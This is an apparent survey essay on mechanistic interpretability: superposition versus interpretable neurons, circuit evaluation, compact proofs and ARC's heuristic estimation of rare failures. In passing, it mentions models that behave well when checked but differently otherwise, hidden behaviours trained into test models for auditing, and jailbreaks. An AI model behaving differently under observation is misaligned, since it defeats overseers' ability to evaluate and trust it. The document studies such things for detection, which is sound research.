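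Jerpelea could identify the current direction from the new model's activity 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from recognising the effect of each nudge, because a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere still reached about 52%. The arrangement of the directions is better evidence that the model learned the hidden process. The true order fitted the model's internal geometry best out of the 2,520 ways to order eight items on a ring, but was unremarkable in the controls. So a transformer can pick up a hidden process from realistic text, but the ring was fairly faint, and Jerpelea needed a targeted search to find it despite knowing what to look for.

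Computational mechanics also does not address the problem that the no-free-lunch theorem raises. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that describing an ideal learner doesn't predict how a network will handle kinds of sequence it never saw in training. The belief states for these sequences are new to the network, and what it does with them depends on which old ones it treats as similar.

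### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, asks more generally when two minds that learn about the same world will form the same concepts. In online essays from 2021, he proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that because of how the world is structured, a wide variety of minds will settle on the same summaries of it. For example, a container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about it that matters at a distance depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system's internal concepts should often correspond to human ones, which would make it easier to specify what people want from the system.

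In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell proved a precise version. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

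If a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time and you flip it in two batches of 100, the type of coin is very nearly a natural latent. This is because you can be almost certain of the type from either batch, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one batch from the other.

To prove this, suppose one mind has a latent Λ that satisfies mediation, and another has a latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, yet each determines Λ′. Independent parts can always yield the same value of Λ′ only if just one value is possible, so Λ must determine Λ′. If both latents meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the two minds have the same concept under different names.

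The result also holds approximately, which matters because real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. Let m be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and let r₁ and r₂ be the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing X₁ or X₂. Then

uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ ≤ m + r₁ + r₂

Some data have no useful natural latent, such as two random bits that agree 90% of the time. One mind might treat the first bit as the underlying cause, and another might choose the second. Both predict the data perfectly, but their latents differ a tenth of the time. Redundancy fails because neither bit can be inferred with certainty from the other.

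The theorem also assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the observations and divide them into the same parts. It doesn't establish that photographs or text contain natural latents, or that gradient descent would find them, though Wentworth's broader hypothesis depends on both.

The comparisons of vision and language models fit the idea fairly well. A photograph and its caption both show that the subject is a car, but usually only the photograph shows its pose, so the models should agree on the category and differ on the details. However, this explains a result that was already known. A proper test would first calculate the natural latents of a dataset and then look for them in networks trained on it, as Shai and colleagues did in 2024 with beliefs about a three-state process.

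## Whether single neurons can be understood after all

A researcher looking for a concept inside a network has to decide which parts to examine. The single neuron is the obvious choice because it computes one number, which later neurons use. But in the early 2020s, many interpretability researchers came to think neurons were the wrong unit and the field needed a new one. One of the people who had convinced them of this changed his mind in October 2026.

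### The neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one neuron at a time. Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons were full of curves. Drawings of curves also excited it, but straight lines and sharp corners did not. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started. They could also read a method for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

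Other neurons could not be explained this way. One in a late layer, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these had nothing in common and called such neurons polysemantic. The optimised images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". If two polysemantic neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can study individually.

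Olah and colleagues also suggested a cause. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons that detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was packing extra features into a limited number of neurons, which they called superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic and Harvard worked out how such packing could function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction. The outputs of two neurons are the two coordinates of a point in a plane, and a feature moves that point along its own arrow. Two features can have perpendicular arrows and never disturb each other. A third can fit only if the arrows overlap, for example by pointing 120° apart:

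A = (1, 0), B = (−0.50, 0.87), C = (−0.50, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum and that feature's arrow, then replacing any negative result with zero. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, which is the interference between them.

| Active features | Raw readings of A, B, C | Readings after removing negatives |
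|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, recovers two at half strength when they occur together, and recovers none when all three do. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% do.

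Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The second one gives 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C, so someone who studied it alone would find two unrelated meanings, one for each sign.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. For a network without the step that removes negatives, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

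where Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their arrows overlap. In this linear case, it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. Removing negatives changes the balance, because negative interference then costs nothing as long as only one feature is active.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. When features were usually active, a network with two dimensions for five features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon have a product of about 0.31, and the network could cancel this positive interference by subtracting a small constant from each reading. The switch from dropping a feature to overlapping it with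 others was abrupt, like a phase change.

A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which every feature would have its own neuron. But they had built their artificial data to have rare features, and more features than neurons, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

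They also could not settle on a definition of a feature. Counting any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car, while counting only properties that people understand would exclude anything a network learns that we don't yet understand. They used a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

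Polysemantic neurons have been observed, and superposition is one explanation for them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. The simplest is that two features may have perpendicular arrows that don't line up with the neurons. If one feature raises both of two neurons, and another raises the first and lowers the second, each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Many researchers nevertheless came to treat superposition as the main cause.

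### The search for a new unit

If superposition is the cause, studying neurons one at a time is hopeless, and researchers have to recover the hidden arrows first. They usually try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity x as a sum of a few arrows from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is an arrow, each f is the strength of a feature on the current input, and b is a constant. In the basic version, training minimises

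‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises every active feature, so most strengths end up at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They extracted many features that people could interpret and proposed features as a better unit of analysis than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the same method to the original image classifier. It found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that in AlexNet, another image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete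 and more easily understood explanations than single neurons did.

The new unit had a serious problem because a sparse autoencoder's copy of a model's activity is incomplete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage by replacing the activity at one point in a language model with the autoencoder's copy. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, even though raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a circuit would also require autoencoders at several layers, which could make the damage worse.

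Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that it is hard to convert a loss into an amount of computation, and that nobody knew how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Nanda still guessed that they could be useful. The missing part matters more in an explanation than it would in a summary, because nobody knows whether the behaviour being explained depends on it.

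### Cammarata's reversal

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons because it misread a few famous examples. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products.

The first example is the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He and his co-authors had ruled out this kind of common feature in 2020. If he is right, the neuron always had one meaning and its observers lacked the concept, like the imaginary scientist who measured entropy without knowing what it was. The tests that worked for curve detectors would suit this claim too. A plain drawing of a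 V should excite the neuron, and a cat's face with the V painted out should not.

Cammarata objects to the second example, the circuit from cars to dogs. If the network had stored its car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to combine those neurons in the right proportions to recover it. He reports that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

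When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier result to design flaws that made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools that made them look even harder to interpret.

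The retrained network might be easier to understand than the one people had struggled with, so this result alone doesn't show that they misread the earlier one. A better test is to look at networks with too few neurons, since that is where superposition should appear. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small ones used broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. A small network had one neuron for cars, for example, where a large one had several for particular kinds of car. This is a problem for the definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues preferred, because if neurons keep getting more specific as networks grow, there may be no final list of features for a sufficiently large network to reach.

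Neurons in language models had looked even less interpretable. In 2023, by Cammarata's account, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project he had started at OpenAI found at best 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He now estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output, so the neuron in the triangle example that gives 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C would count as two poles with one job each.

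He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it gains related uses, which lead to further uses. One neuron started by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic, but someone who followed its development would see a reason for each step.

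The weakness of this idea is that it can justify almost any grouping of concepts, because an investigator who looks hard enough can usually find some link between two concepts, and a chain of links can connect nearly any pair. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak a response one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong responses, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. He treats the percentages as a rough guide and is more interested in why different uses share a neuron.

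He concludes that researchers can study a network directly, without untangling it first. He recommends "rapid normal science", borrowing Kuhn's phrase for routine work within an accepted framework, and expects AI agents to run the experiments in large numbers. On that view, the field doesn't need the new unit of analysis that many researchers had been waiting for, and can go back to working through neurons, its original unit.

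### What the tests found

Other researchers had begun studying neurons again before the essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from a sparse autoencoder. They traced how a model makes a verb agree with its subject and found a circuit of about 100 neurons that controls this agreement.

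In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 neurons that responded most strongly, out of 4,096 in each layer's chosen experts, and set the other 92% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

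Bushnaq's method converts a rise in loss into an equivalent reduction in training computation. With the exponent of 0.050 for computation that OpenAI measured in 2020, a loss 2.9% higher corresponds to about 44% less training computation. This rough figure is much lower than the 90% or more that Bushnaq estimated for a single sparse autoencoder in 2024, even though Tigges and colleagues removed neurons throughout the model. The comparison is not entirely fair to sparse autoencoders, because they have improved since then and aim for shorter lists of active units.

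Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. Labels are easy to invent after the fact, so they checked whether the descriptions predicted anything:

- A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they thought a simulation could repair.
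- Agents wrote new text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is weaker than it sounds, because random text rarely mentions Colorado. Even a vague description would identify the passages that activate a Colorado neuron, but distinguishing them from passages about Utah would be harder. The third result is more convincing, because a wrong description would be a poor guide to writing a passage that activates the neuron more strongly than any previous one. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some are polysemantic. Their Colorado neuron, for instance, has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

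In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas most earlier work examined what makes it fire. A neuron in a transformer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current output. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it has two unrelated functions, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

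Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Knowledge of a particular fact was usually spread over many neurons, so they had to change many to make the model get it wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

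The 1% figure depends on their reading tool, the J-lens, which translates activity inside a model into words by averaging its effects over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they have since built an improved version. Because the tool lists the words a neuron promotes, it could also miss a contribution that has no convenient word.

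All the sparsity figures in Goodfire's companion paper come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In four families of ordinary, dense models, the share of neurons needed fell with size, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the number needed rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

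| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own figure also looks less striking in this study. Tigges and colleagues left untouched an extra expert in the model that is active for every token. When that expert's neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens before they reach the experts, because a neuron that receives only one kind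 of token will look specialised.

Despite its title, the study doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because it counts neurons and doesn't examine what they mean. The team has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. The study's results do suggest that reading a model neuron by neuron gets harder as models get larger, even if every neuron is perfectly clear. If each neuron needed for a prediction had a ten-word label, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would take almost three million words.

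*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) examines transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and learn to imitate what a layer of neurons computes. Many of their features were copies of single neurons, and only these reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. This is good evidence that the neurons are real units and that many learned features are partly accidents of training. But the features that did not reappear still represented many interpretable concepts that the neurons did not.

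*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of mixing. It describes a language model built so that a fixed number of neurons fire on each pass. When the researchers tested these neurons, they found that each has a single meaning that people can understand. They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. So superposition can occur in a language model, at least when it learns by copying a sparser one. A model that learns directly from text might represent meanings differently, as Cammarata's small image networks seem to.

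### Labels without an explanation

One researcher called the 26,000-word essay a major moment in scientific history, but others were much less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the strongest models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far.

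Potts's first complaint is weaker now that the November papers have backed the hunch with measurements. Nanda's view is easier to defend, because Arora and colleagues had already shown in January that circuits made of neurons could be sparse. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, although they seem to conflict. A person can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be able to explain almost nothing the model does.

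Someone could correctly label the neurons of the network that learned modular addition by the waves they respond to and still not know that the network adds numbers, because the explanation is in how the waves combine. Cammarata says that open questions remain about how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

The connections between neurons may be hard to interpret even if every neuron is labeled perfectly. Neurons in different layers are connected through the residual stream, which in a large model has thousands of dimensions but carries signals from hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The signals therefore have to overlap, like the three arrows in a plane. If one neuron writes along arrow A and a later neuron reads along arrow B, the connection between them is −0.5, even if the two are unrelated and never fire on the same text. Turner,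 Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model. Someone who reads the weights without knowing which inputs occur together could mistake interference weights for part of the computation.

Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic, but their point would hold even if Cammarata were completely right about neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two, arguing that the residual stream uses superposition and the neurons do not, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is correct, features overlap in the stream that connects the neurons but not in the neurons themselves, which would explain why labelling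 has gone so well lately while explaining whole computations remains difficult.

A neuron's contribution might also mean different things at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders and many readings of single neurons rely on the assumption that a vector stands for one concept and that adding more of it means more of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each produced one behaviour but produced an unrelated third when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be unlike anything the model uses by itself. He rejects that objection because nobody has defined which vectors are natural, though he accepts that some directions may fit the assumption.

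To be useful for safety, labels should predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text Goodfire used and proposes harder material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. testingthewaters also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

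Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some early evidence on practical use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into test models. Because neurons need no extra training, they would be attractive even if they only matched trained methods.

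Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, because tools for reading networks are easier to sell if customers believe that networks are readable. It has also changed its view of how to read them. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital about an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, advertises "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". The company has thus promoted both a method for resolving superposition and the claim that superposition was mostly a misdiagnosis. It deserves credit for changing its mind in public, but results from outside the company should carry extra weight.

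Explaining what neurons compute, rather than just labeling them, also requires agreement on what a circuit is. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them in the original network, so it exists regardless of the input. Arora and colleagues' verb-agreement circuit is a set of neurons that matter for a particular task, and its size depends partly on the smallest effect the researchers choose to count. Tigges and colleagues divide even a single neuron's connections into several subcircuits, according to what the neuron does in different contexts.

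*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts with the question of how circuits might compete to survive gradient descent, as organisms compete under natural selection. It concludes that the harder problem is saying where one circuit stops and another begins. It tentatively proposes grouping the parts that training strengthens or removes together. The definition of a circuit would then depend on how the network learned, and nobody could find its boundary from the finished weights alone.

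## Defining what counts as an explanation

Researchers who disagree about where a circuit ends have no shared standard for settling the question. Interpretability has many methods for producing explanations, but few for deciding whether an explanation is correct, complete or better than a rival. Some researchers think a formal standard for judging explanations is what the field still needs.

### The network that adds by rotation

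The best-understood trained network is probably a small transformer that learned modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It has one layer with 512 neurons and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs early on, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

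A clock adds modulo 12 by rotation. If its hand turns by 9 hours and then by 5, it points at 2. The network does the same on circles with 113 positions. It converts each number into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles with standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

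sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single value of k would be unreliable, because a wrong answer can land at almost the same angle as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

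This algorithm would work, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues found waves at these five frequencies throughout the network's activity. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores. The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

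The explanation also accounts for the sudden jump in accuracy. The rotation mechanism formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs stayed low, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when that would happen.

Few people dispute this explanation, but no rule determines whether 95% of the variation is enough. Researchers often judge a circuit by whether it is faithful (it reproduces the behaviour), complete and minimal. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that widely used formal definitions of these criteria don't match the words' ordinary meanings. Under these definitions, removing parts can make an incomplete circuit complete, and a circuit that passes all three tests can contain a smaller one that also passes them.

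### Explanations as short proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose grading an explanation of a network by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it allows, and how high an accuracy that proof guarantees, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that work.

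They tested this on 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. For the sequence 10, 31, 30, 12, about 77% of its attention goes to 31 and 23% to 30.

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The shortest proofs use the mechanism and check the attention and the copying largely separately.

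| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the mechanism, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Among some proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, so its tightness seems to measure how well the explanation fits. Measuring this fit is the main use of these proofs, since an ordinary test would measure the accuracy with less computation, as with compression bounds. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

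The method works poorly when an explanation leaves parts out, because the proof must allow for the largest errors those parts could cause. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is usually about 1 in size. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 100. The next layer can increase this overestimate, so after a few layers the guarantee may be useless even though the real errors are small.

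This happened even with a one-layer model. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short reason why random errors fail to build up across a network. If so, better interpretability would not fix the proofs. A proof also needs an exact statement of the task, which is easy to give for "pick the largest number", but nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer.

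### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has been trying to develop such arguments since before that project. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians often reason about two quantities when nobody knows how they are related. A reasonable first guess is that they are unrelated, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The guess can be overturned if someone later points out a connection. The paper calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

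Their main example concerns pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near a million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. But if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, this and the other known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence for x and x + 1 would give a badly wrong estimate, because one of the two is always even. The accuracy of a heuristic argument therefore depends on whether people have noticed the connections between the quantities it treats as independent.

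The same reasoning works inside a network. Suppose a neuron's input varies according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) σ. A ReLU then replaces the negative values with zero. The average output is

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

and a similar calculation gives a variance of about 0.34σ². Neither result requires running any samples through the network.

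Now suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up three such outputs with weights 0.5, −1 and 2. Its average input is 1.5 × 0.4σ = 0.6σ. Its spread depends on whether the three outputs rise and fall together. With no reason to think that they do, the algorithm adds up their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

(0.25 + 1 + 4) × 0.34σ² ≈ 1.8σ²

The spread is therefore about 1.3σ. The algorithm can treat this input as roughly normal too and go on to the next layer. If two of the three neurons receive the same earlier signals, their outputs may be correlated, which is a reason to revise the estimate. A more careful version of the algorithm tracks such correlations.

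Unexplained errors no longer ruin the calculation, because the algorithm presumes that they mostly cancel, but the result is no longer guaranteed. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a general method for weighing heuristic arguments should have, but knew of no method with all six. One of the properties is that an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

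### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center wants to use these methods to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Ordinary testing is too slow if such failures are very rare. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million trials and multiply the results.

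In this example, the method could go wrong if a single hidden cause triggers all three conditions. The true probability could then be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A system that behaves badly on purpose might well contain such a cause. The method is therefore safe only if the explanation includes every important connection inside the network.

In 2025 the Center adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for every kind of network, some algorithm can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network. The algorithm has to handle many randomly chosen questions, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

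The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center cannot yet define formally. Its working rule is that the algorithm must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, a sampling method concludes that it probably always does, while a mechanistic method needs to find a reason in the weights before concluding this. The rule is meant to deal with models that behave well whenever they are being checked but may behave differently otherwise.

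Early experiments were discouraging. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton, his team tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than sophisticated methods that treated the models as black boxes. The team then moved to simpler networks.

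That work has gone better. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and up to 256 neurons per layer. Their algorithm passes averages, correlations and more complex statistics from layer to layer, much as in the calculation above. Its best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling in wider networks.

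They also tested rare events in networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%. With the same computation, sampling would miss such an event about 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the basic idea works, at least in untrained networks.

Trained networks are much harder to handle, because training selects weights that work together, and the presumption of independence does not account for this. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another network that had random weights. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights start to change. The Center had also made progress in 2025 on networks with one trained layer, without fully solving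 the problem.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC has no general way to describe the structure that training creates or to give it to an estimator. It says ARC doesn't "have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". A related plan to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

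It is also unclear how much an explanation may assume without deriving it. An explanation could list as separate facts that a model expects apples to fall and that it expects pears to fall, or derive both from something like a theory of gravity. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a standard for this choice should exist, because a similar choice already gets settled in training when a network has too few weights to memorise every fact. This argument gives reason to hope that a standard exists, but it doesn't specify one.

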